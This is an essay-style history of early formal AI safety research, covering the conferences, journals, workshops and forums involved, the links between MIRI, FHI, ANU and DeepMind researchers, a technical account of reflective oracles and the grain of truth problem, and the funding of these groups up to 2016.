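AGI-11 was the largest AGI conference up to then, with more than 200 people. Google hosted it on its campus in Mountain View, between a neural networks conference in nearby San Jose and that year's AAAI conference in San Francisco. Academics who normally went only to the larger conferences came to have a look, as did local software engineers and futurists, many of whom already knew the Singularity Institute. Peter Norvig, Google's head of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the meeting and made it clear that he did not work on AGI himself. Demis Hassabis, who had founded DeepMind nine months earlier, said in a session on neuroscience that AGI researchers still had no strong theory of how sensory processing connects to abstract concepts.

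Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks (2011), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, count 28 full papers and 26 short ones, but *AGI 2011* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 27 and 24. The counts probably differ because three authors withdrew. The organisers required an author of each paper to attend, and anybody with two papers had to register twice, which could be expensive for someone without a university to pay.

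Five of the 51 printed papers dealt with safety. The two by Orseau and Ring take up the book's first twenty pages. Waser's is ten pages long, while Dewey's on value learning and Yudkowsky's on complex values are short papers of six pages each. Six pages is enough space to state an equation and argue for it, but not to work out how anyone would supply its two probability distributions. Yudkowsky's paper is titled "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" in the book, but the list of accepted papers gives the longer title by which most people now cite it.

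The same book contains "On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision", a four-page paper in which Schmidhuber, Dan Ciresan and three colleagues described neural networks that ran on graphics processors and had won several image-recognition contests. The paper looks more important now, because a year later another team's network of the same general kind won the largest such contest by a wide margin, and mainstream machine learning turned to this approach. None of the five safety papers is about neural networks, because they deal with agents defined by equations that leave out, by design, how the learning is done.

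Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their pair of papers. The organisers named the prize after Ray Solomonoff, who had recently died. AGI Conference's *Accepted Papers* (2011) lists the sponsor as KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, which also paid for the Kurzweil Prizes for best paper and best idea. One of those went to a paper co-written by Schmidhuber, an editor of the volume. The organisers praised the work on delusion and mortality for bringing abstract theory closer to real machines, and the award had little to do with danger.

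### In Oxford, December 2012

FHI and Oxford's programme on the impacts of future technology, where Vincent Müller worked, held a second meeting alongside the next conference, AGI-12. It was called "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI-Impacts, and took place at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December. *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller's editorial, says the AGI community made the first approach. About 150 people attended AGI-12, and the vast majority also went to AGI-Impacts, which was free for them, so people trying to build AGI heard at length about its risks.

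Most of the mathematical papers appeared in the main conference. dblp's *AGI 2012* lists two by Hibbard, two by Orseau and Ring, one by Dewey on decisions, and one by Abram Demski on assigning probabilities to logical statements, a problem MIRI later took up. AGI-Impacts attracted the non-mathematical arguments. The organisers had asked, among other things, how to ensure "scientific rigour in this non-experimental academic field", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

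They received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities. This was a sensible precaution in a field where most people knew each other. The call for papers asked for an abstract of 400 to 800 words. If the reviewers read only that, they could judge whether an idea was promising but couldn't check a substantial proof, which wouldn't fit in that space.

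Müller then edited a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in 2014. Of the 11 papers and two keynote talks, nine arrived in time and passed his own review, which included a check with plagiarism software. Six of the nine were the pieces by Omohundro, Armstrong and his colleagues, Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Kornai, and Potapov and Rodionov. In the other three, Ted Goertzel argued that progress would come to depend more on attempts at general intelligence, Miles Brundage thought the nature of ethics itself seriously limited what anyone could achieve by giving a machine a system of ethics, and Sandberg asked whether a software copy of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer.

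A special issue in an established journal reached university libraries and the databases that academics search, which forum posts did not. Its editor, Müller, wasn't sure the subject was ready. "There is a serious question whether rigorous work is even possible at this point", he wrote, because nobody knew what the machines in question would be like and the existing technology was too unspecific to narrow the possibilities. If the machines were far cleverer than people, even a great deal of knowledge about them might not make their behaviour predictable. He worried that the contributors' efforts might come to look like theology, but he published the papers because he thought cautious progress was better than none.

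Müller also had a more precise objection, which applies to the formal papers as well as to the ones he was editing. Nearly everyone assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals. He thought it might have none, and he doubted that anything could have goals, as opposed to a "technical 'utility function'", without being able to feel pleasure and pain. The proofs about AIXI are rigorous either way, but no referee could tell from them whether a superintelligence would resemble AIXI.

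The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper", named in the centenary year of Alan Turing's birth. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, the prize was for exceptional research on safe architectures or goals for AGI, and presenters at either meeting could win. The conference's own criteria did not mention such research. Hibbard won the prize, but it is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because he became a research associate of the institute the same month. Still, his long quarrel with Yudkowsky makes it hard to call the choice partisan.

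Müller noticed that only one submission had the word "singularity" in its title or subtitle, and he thought the term was "pretty much discredited in academic circles". The prize's sponsor dropped the word from its own name a month after the conference.

### A journal, and reports without referees

The AGI community also had an open-access journal, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang has edited since it began in December 2009. Hibbard published *Model-based Utility Functions* there in 2012, with worked examples that a conference paper would have had to cut for space. Journal referees can ask for revisions, whereas conference reviewers mostly accept or reject a paper as it is. The journal's referees and readers must have overlapped heavily with those of the conferences, though, so its papers got more thorough review from much the same people.

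MIRI often published its own work as technical reports. Its 2013 reports included Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for handling dangerous AI, which Müller cited as a report before a journal published it. The reports didn't need outside review, so researchers could release long arguments immediately and label them unfinished. This suited the tiling paper, which had only partial solutions. Most of the people willing to check the logic already followed MIRI.

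Informal checking could still be demanding. Timothy Gowers commented within hours on MIRI's draft on self-referring probabilities, which came out of the November 2012 workshop. Few conferences could have assigned a Fields medallist to review it. But nobody could count on a mathematician of his standing taking an interest in the next paper.

### Workshops and the 2016 colloquium

After the November 2012 workshop in Berkeley, MIRI held such workshops regularly as part of its research. At each one, a handful of mathematicians and programmers, some on staff and many from outside, spent several days on one or two problems. The group that studied the proof-based prisoner's dilemma programs made much of its progress at a workshop in April 2013. Participants tested proposals on a whiteboard by trying to break them. This was a good way to find mistakes in proofs, but it was a poor check on whether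 the problems were worth solving, because everyone who came already thought they might be.

In May and June 2016, MIRI and FHI held the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI in Berkeley. Over about three weeks, invited speakers gave talks, and smaller workshops covered subjects such as transparency and how to specify what people want. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who had just been president of AAAI and had given a keynote at AGI-13. Neither belonged to the groups that had proved the early theorems. Nobody refereed the talks, but inviting such speakers was a way to get criticism from researchers who did not share MIRI's starting point.

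### Forums

Some of the work never became a paper. Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, worked out much of an alternative decision theory in LessWrong posts from 2009 onwards, and proof-based cooperation between programs grew partly out of those discussions. Review on a forum comes after publication, when readers vote a post up or down and anybody can point out errors in the comments, often the same day. Votes measure how interesting or persuasive readers find a post, not whether it is correct, and nobody is obliged to check a hard proof.

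LessWrong members also pointed readers to the conferences. One announced Orseau and Ring's prize and linked to both papers. Another passed on an extended deadline in *agi 12 conference in oxford in december* (2012), thinking some readers might want to submit.

In 2015 MIRI set up the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical posts, and gave full posting rights to only a small group of contributors. The posts were like research notes, with partial proofs, counterexamples and corrections to recent ideas. This was quick and let collaborators in different cities see each other's mistakes, but hardly anyone else could follow them. In 2018 the Alignment Forum replaced the site and took over its posts.

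### Near the mainstream

By 2015 some of these researchers were trying to publish closer to mainstream AI. That January, at a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's annual conference in Austin, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong presented *Corrigibility* and Armstrong presented *Motivated Value Selection*. The following year's workshop, in Phoenix, included a paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares on instrumental goals and one by Jessica Taylor of MIRI on "quantilizers". These are agents that choose at random from, say, the best 1% of their options instead of taking the one they score highest, which may rank first only because of a scoring error.

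Workshop organisers mainly look for papers that fit the theme and will start a good discussion. *Corrigibility*, which left its problem open, suited a workshop well and might have been harder to place at a main conference. The audience was new and included ethicists, lawyers and working AI researchers, though they had all chosen to attend a workshop on ethics. Evans and colleagues' paper on ignorant and inconsistent agents appeared at the main AAAI conference in 2016, which is usually ranked above a workshop.

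The proofs got their hardest examination at three conferences on the theory of learning and uncertainty, which are UAI, the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT). Their reviewers could follow a convergence proof and would expect it to be both correct and new. Hutter's group and Orseau published there repeatedly:

| Conference | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ALT 2010 | Orseau | AIXI can stop exploring too early |
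| ALT 2011 | Lattimore and Hutter | An agent that does as well as possible in the long run |
| COLT 2015 | Leike and Hutter | How far AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine |
| UAI 2015 | Leike and Hutter | How uncomputable AIXI is |
| UAI 2016 | Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter | Drawing one candidate environment at random and acting on it |
| UAI 2016 | Orseau and Armstrong | Learning agents that people can interrupt |

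Only the last of these is about safety. The others are about learning, and a reviewer could judge them without an opinion on whether machines will become dangerous. Reviewers could judge Orseau and Armstrong's theorems in the same way, because the results concern Q-learning and Sarsa, which every reviewer in the field would have known. UAI met that June in Jersey City. AGI-16 followed three weeks later in New York, and its proceedings open with the Canberra group's three papers on self-modification, wireheading and death.

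## How did people and ideas move between the groups?

The 2016 UAI conference, where Orseau and Armstrong published their paper on interruptible agents, also accepted a joint paper by one author from the ANU in Canberra and two from MIRI. Until then, the two groups had studied similar agents separately. Researchers moved between groups almost as rarely as they wrote joint papers. Most of the moves that are easy to confirm were to DeepMind or a grant-maker. Ideas spread more through talks, blogs and borrowed definitions.

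### Who worked where

The table lists the positions held by eleven people, taken mainly from the author lines of their papers. A question mark means "not checked", so the person may well have held a position that year.

| Person | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | DeepMind | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Marcus Hutter | ANU | ANU | ANU | Google DeepMind and ANU |
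| Joel Veness | University of Alberta | ? | ? | ? |
| Laurent Orseau | AgroParisTech | ? | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Tor Lattimore | ANU, as Hutter's student | ? | ? | ? |
| Jan Leike | ? | ? | ANU | Anthropic |
| Tom Everitt | ? | ? | ANU (still there in 2018) | ? |
| Daniel Filan | ? | ? | ANU | ? |
| Daniel Dewey | Research associate, Singularity Institute | FHI | Open Philanthropy by about early 2017 | ? |
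| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | FHI | FHI, and research associate of MIRI | ? |
| Jessica Taylor | ? | ? | MIRI | Median Group |

Abram Demski, who published on probabilities for logical statements in 2012, also belongs among these researchers, but I have not checked what positions he held on any of the four dates.

The best-documented route ran from universal AI research to DeepMind. Legg, Hutter's former student in Lugano, took it first. Ten months after he founded the company, he and Veness published *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turned his and Hutter's measure of intelligence into a test that a computer can run. The original measure adds up an agent's performance over every computable environment, which is impossible to calculate. The test instead generates random programs to serve as environments, one bit at a time, and averages the agent's reward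 over the sample. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so shorter programs carry more weight, as in the theory. The test discards any program that computes for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. It also runs each environment twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

The test also shows that an idea could move between groups when its author did not. Hibbard had proved that a bad choice of universal machine can ruin the measure, and Legg and Veness accepted this as the worst case. They expected the measure to work better for ordinary learning programs on a fairly natural machine, so they chose a language with only eight basic symbols.

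Orseau had moved from Paris to DeepMind by 2016, and Hutter now works for both the company and the ANU. Hutter, Legg and Orseau co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (2026) with others. Hutter, Orseau and Veness also wrote *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) with eight others, according to the reference list of *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). Leike had moved from Canberra to the AI company Anthropic by 2025. Filan may have moved from Canberra to Berkeley, but his later positions were not checked.

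Dewey is the main example of a move from the Singularity Institute to FHI, though "move" may be too strong, since he had only been a research associate at the institute before FHI hired him in 2012. In 2015 he helped the Future of Life Institute run a grants competition. He then became the officer in charge of AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also became FHI's largest donor. Muehlhauser left MIRI in May 2015 to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines Wiki. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff who understood the work and had former colleagues among its grant applicants.

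FHI's influence also spread through other people who left. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012. Allan Dafoe set up FHI's programme on AI governance in 2017 and was at Google DeepMind by 2026.

### Ties that were not jobs

FHI helped create LessWrong, the forum where many of MIRI's supporters met. Sandberg recounts that LessWrong grew out of FHI's group blog, Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. In January 2011, two months after he founded DeepMind, Hassabis gave a talk at FHI's first conference on AI, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was circulating. Leike joined a discussion of AI safety at FHI in January 2018.

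MIRI published Armstrong's introductory book *Smarter Than Us* in 2014. In May 2015 it organised a conference with the Cambridge centre on how an agent should predict its own actions. MIRI's workshops and online forum brought in people who never joined its staff.

In the acknowledgements of their 2016 paper, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein thanked Hutter and Everitt for comments. Two years later, Everitt and colleagues thanked Kaj Sotala, a former Singularity Institute staff member, for comments on their review.

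That review also suggests how much the groups' interests had come to overlap. MIRI's agenda covered corrigibility under "error-tolerant" design, and DeepMind worked on a related property it called interruptibility. MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" corresponded to what DeepMind called self-modification. The overlap alone doesn't show whether the groups learnt these problems from one another or came to them separately.

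### Two agents that must predict each other

Most of the period's theorems concern a single agent. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) considered several agents that share a world and have to learn about each other. Each agent starts by giving some probability to every strategy in a range that the others might be following, then updates these probabilities as it makes observations.

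The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that such players come close to a Nash equilibrium if they repeat the same game forever. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their result requires each player's starting beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to what the others are really doing.

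It is hard for a player's beliefs to include the other players' true strategies when those players are just as clever. Suppose two players each have beliefs over the same class of strategies and play a best response to those beliefs. For each player's beliefs to include the other's true strategy, the class must contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. AIXI does not meet this requirement. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so it does not consider an environment that contains a second AIXI.

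Some small classes of strategies contain the best response to any beliefs about their members. One such class, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consists of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate for a while and then defect for good, which is itself in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class, since, for example, returning to cooperation with a forgiving opponent can be better.

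### An oracle that may toss a coin

MIRI's contribution was the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. An oracle in this sense is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer cannot. Here the question is whether a program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs, so the oracle must answer questions about its own answers. The rules are

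$$P(T(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad P(T(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer either way, or at random. If the program sometimes runs forever without an output, the oracle may assign that leftover probability in any way.

This freedom removes the obvious paradox, in which a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

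- If $q$ is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always say no. Then $q$ is 0, which is a contradiction.
- If $q$ is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always say yes, which is a contradiction too.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may answer at random in that case, and its answers are consistent.

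An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. For a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1)/2$, the agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random.

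Leike and colleagues use the class of everything that a program can compute with the oracle's help. This class includes every computable strategy, a weighted mixture of the whole class, and the best response to that mixture, which an agent can find by querying the oracle. An agent whose beliefs cover the class therefore has a grain of truth even when its opponents are agents of the same kind. The problem is related to the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent could not trust an equal. Here an agent can predict an equal, because the oracle answers at random where a fixed answer would cause a contradiction.

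The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues supplied a procedure that makes tentative answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs for $k$ steps to check whether the answers break the rules, and then refines them and moves on to the next question. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries other answers. The answers eventually settle, so this oracle is limit-computable.

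### What the agents converge to

The results depend on what the agents know and how they choose.

| What the agents know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and everyone's strategies | Best response | A Nash equilibrium exists, even for situations that never arise |
| The repeated game, and that the others learn as they do | Best response to their beliefs | They come within any chosen margin of an equilibrium |
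| Neither the game nor the strategies | Best response to their beliefs | They may never reach one |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | They probably come within any chosen margin, and ever more probably over time |

The failure in the third row comes from bad starting beliefs. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win two-thirds by always showing tails. But she believes that any departure from heads will almost certainly bring zero reward forever, so she never tries it. A similar belief keeps the first player from changing his sequence. Leike and Hutter had shown in 2015 that a Bayesian agent can hold such beliefs indefinitely.

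Canberra also supplied the remedy, Thompson sampling, which is the name for acting on one randomly drawn environment at a time. The random draws keep an agent exploring. In the joint paper, if every agent uses it, then for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that

$$V^{*}(h) - V^{\pi}(h) < \varepsilon$$

tends to 1 for each of them. Here $h$ is the history the agent has lived through, $V^{\pi}$ is what its own strategy will earn from there, and $V^{*}$ is the most that any strategy could. The agents may still respond badly in situations they never meet.

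The paper gives no useful bound on how long this takes. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. For example, two players who always defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium. The theorem matters to safety mainly as groundwork for reasoning about several machines at once.

Leike included the multi-agent proofs in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the result for known games, and they gave a proof. That result is the one closest to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Leike and Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote the correction. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming that all players share the same oracle. They suggest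 the assumption might suit members of one culture, or the parts of a single mind, better than strangers.

### Was it a network?

The four groups rarely wrote papers together. Four formal papers from 2010 to 2016 have authors from two of the groups.

| Paper | Groups | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* (2015) | MIRI and FHI | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Armstrong |
| *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) | ANU and DeepMind | Leike, Lattimore, Orseau, Hutter |
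| *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) | DeepMind and FHI | Orseau, Armstrong |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) | ANU and MIRI | Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein |

A full search of workshop papers and technical notes might add a few more joint papers. The count also depends on who counts as a member of each group. Armstrong was a research associate of MIRI, so his work with FHI colleagues could count as joint work too. But all four papers date from 2015 or later, and three of them appeared at the same conference. Only *Corrigibility* and *Safely Interruptible Agents* are directly about safety.

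Armstrong, Orseau, Leike and Fallenstein each co-wrote two of the four papers. Fallenstein wrote one with Armstrong, Armstrong one with Orseau, Orseau one with Leike, and Leike one with Fallenstein.

The researchers knew each other, read each other's drafts and met at the same few events, but until about 2015 the groups seem to have worked mostly separately on related problems. None of the four papers was written jointly by ANU and FHI, though Everitt and Hutter at ANU based their remedy for wireheading on a principle they could take from Armstrong's paper without working with him.

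## Who paid for the research?

The groups borrowed each other's ideas but had separate funders. MIRI relied almost entirely on private donors. FHI relied mainly on one Oxford school, and Hutter's group at the ANU relied mainly on Australian government grants. DeepMind was funded by investors and then by Google. MIRI's accounts are the easiest to follow and show spending of about $8 million from 2010 to 2016.

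Announcements can make such sums look larger than they were. A grant often covers several years, so only part of it adds to any one year's budget. A pledge is only a promise, and it may depend on what other people give. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* credits Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, with half of a $400,000 matching fund for the Singularity Institute in 2007. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, lists $125,000 from him that year. He may have paid the rest later, or other donors may not have given enough to trigger it.

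### MIRI's donors

Thiel first backed the institute in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. In early 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. If these rough figures were right, he provided at least a third of their income. *SIAI* reports heavy reliance on a few large donors, where its author had expected a broad base of small ones.

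Live Forever Club puts the Thiel Foundation's total at over $1,627,000. The site is not an authority on charity finance, but the figure is plausible. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* seems to list donors from largest to smallest, and the foundation comes directly after Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives Tallinn's lifetime total as $1,631,447, though MIRI's totals include matching money that a donor's gifts brought in.

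According to staff at the Singularity Institute, Tallinn spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for somebody with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and became a donor when he found nobody. He and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans then offered to match donations made between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011 dollar for dollar, up to $125,000. The institute's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) made a second offer of the same size, with Evans again among the backers.

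The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give the yearly totals, here in thousands of dollars:

| Year | Income | Donations | Spending | Wages, excluding executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 645 | 0 |
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 956 | 27 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 1,314 | 189 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 702 | 80 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 948 | 254 |
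| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,584 | 1,653 | 431 |
| 2016 | 2,359 | 2,278 | 1,765 | 642 |

Donations exceed income in 2014 because the institute lost $129,000 on assets it sold. In 2011 almost 30% of its income came from services, mainly the Singularity Summit, and it lost that income when it sold the conference. The last column shows what the turn to mathematics cost in wages for staff below executive level, which rose eightfold between 2013 and 2016, though some of those staff were not researchers. In early 2011, Peter de Blanc received room, board and $1,500 a month, while Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year.

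Small donors mattered more as MIRI grew. Soares (2015) reported that 263 people had given $631,957 in that summer's fundraiser, MIRI's largest until then. The average gift was about $2,400, but a few large gifts probably made up much of the total. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across MIRI through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments.

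In 2016 Blake Borgeson gave MIRI $300,000, and Open Philanthropy awarded it $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) called the Open Philanthropy award its largest grant so far, though only its second-largest single contribution. The two gifts together equal about a third of that year's donations. MIRI's autumn fundraiser still fell $160,000 short of its basic $750,000 target, and donors made up the difference only in November and December.

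Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead because it had strong reservations about the research, which most of its outside reviewers shared. Part of that grant was a reward for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. A year later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years ($1.25 million a year), aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One very favourable review of *Logical Induction*, by a well-regarded machine learning researcher, had helped to change its mind.

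MIRI's finances have fluctuated much more since then. Its 2021 income of $25.6 million was more than twice its combined income for 2010 to 2016. In 2024 it took in $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that its first fundraiser since 2019 raised $3.4 million, including matching money, against a goal of $6 million.

### FHI's mixture

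Sandberg gives FHI's main sources of money up to 2016:

| Source | Period | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Programme on future technology |
| A private donor | Alongside that programme | £225,000 | Supplement to it |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Risks from insurers' shared models |
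| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | Awards to FHI researchers |
| European Research Council | After *Superintelligence* | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |

He estimates that 60% of the money between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. This split evidently leaves out the last two rows. The other rows total a little over £4 million, or somewhat under £400,000 a year for the whole institute, which worked on several subjects including AI.

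Much of this money was for research on a particular subject. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all relied on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg thinks this work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it to another Oxford institute. An earlier project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement.

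In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, someone writing on FHI's behalf worried that the less relevant research FHI did to pay its bills would also put off private donors. Open Philanthropy largely removed this problem with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though the faculty's hiring freeze kept FHI from spending much of the second grant.

### Public money in Canberra, investors in London

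Hutter's group had no comparable circle of donors. The Australian Research Council, the government's funder of university research, supported the group's work on the theory of learning agents. Salaries for that work also covered the safety papers, so it is impossible to say how much the ANU spent on them.

DeepMind's early investors overlapped with the Singularity Institute's donors. McGill (2025), in *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, says that Thiel committed $2.25 million after he met Hassabis and Legg in 2010, but the figure is uncertain because the source is a personal blog post. McGill also says that Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner in an investment firm, introduced DeepMind to Elon Musk, who invested too. Nosek also helped back the institute's matching offer in the summer of 2011.

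Thiel was therefore paying both for people who warned about AGI and for people who were trying to build it. He may not have seen a conflict. In a talk that New Savanna (2023) transcribes, he remembered the institute as pushing "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" that needed to advance faster and with a little care. This was very different from Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and it suggests that Thiel, the institute's largest early donor, was not paying specifically for mathematical research on safety.

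### The Future of Life Institute's competition

Elon Musk made the period's largest donation. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity run by volunteers. The institute offered about $6 million of it in a first open competition for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes these as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject.

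Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and 37 projects received money. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought Musk's $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Its contribution also let the institute fund projects that lasted one or two years and still spend all of Musk's donation, which had to go out at $2 million a year for three years.

Two of the four groups, FHI and MIRI, did well in the competition. FHI researchers won $1.8 million, about a quarter of the roughly $7.2 million available. Their awards funded a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy and a project on learning human preferences led by Owain Evans. At MIRI, Benja Fallenstein won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. An older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Future of Life Institute's total gifts to MIRI as $250,252, which would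 be about 3% of the money available. IDSIA also won an award, but no project at the ANU or DeepMind appears among the awards. Most of the remaining money went to university researchers who had not worked on formal AI safety, for projects on subjects such as explaining a machine's decisions, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons.

The grant terms probably affected who stayed in the competition. Universities could keep no more than 15% of a grant for overheads, and the organisers advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long application forms were part of the reason. It thought this might also explain why the winners included little research on deep learning, which by then dominated the field.

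Open Philanthropy also published a list of its staff's ties to applicants. Five applicants were or had been associated with FHI, where Open Philanthropy analyst Nick Beckstead had worked. Luke Muehlhauser had recently joined Open Philanthropy's staff from MIRI, which submitted two proposals, and Nate Soares shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. These ties don't show that anybody favoured a friend, and the panel made the final choices. In a field this small, it would have been hard to find people who understood the proposals and knew none of the applicants.

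Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* assessed the results after a year and a half. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. It judged that six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Grant-holders reported 43 peer-reviewed papers across the programme. Many projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

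### How large was the field?

One tally of the field's budgets, organisation by organisation, adds up as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Everything | Technical research only |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2015 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 2016 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| 2017 (partly forecast) | 10.1 | 5.7 |

Total funding nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016. MIRI accounted for all the technical research counted in 2014, but well under half in 2016. The new money went mainly to DeepMind's safety team and the winners of the Future of Life Institute's competition.

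These numbers vary greatly in quality. The compiler took MIRI's budgets from its published figures, which agree with its tax filings, and FHI's from a conversation. The compiler based the DeepMind estimate loosely on Laurent Orseau and three new hires, and the estimate for Google's other AI laboratory on informal conversations that suggested perhaps half of one person's time. The awards to universities came from the competition's public list. The tally files all of FHI's spending under strategy, although FHI employed Armstrong. It may also count MIRI's award twice, and it leaves out the ANU.

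These errors are too small to explain the growth. The levels are less reliable, especially for 2014, when Hutter's group was one of the few proving theorems.

### Did the money shape the work?

Private donors probably funded work that public funders would have refused, at least at the scale of a whole institute. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for supporting MIRI, which it expected to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it could fund. Both were describing their expectations, and neither cites a formal AI safety proposal that a public agency had turned down. The ANU is a partial counterexample, since a publicly funded group there proved theorems about wireheading and self-modification.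 Researchers could spend some of their time on a learning theory grant working on safety, but only if they already had such a grant.

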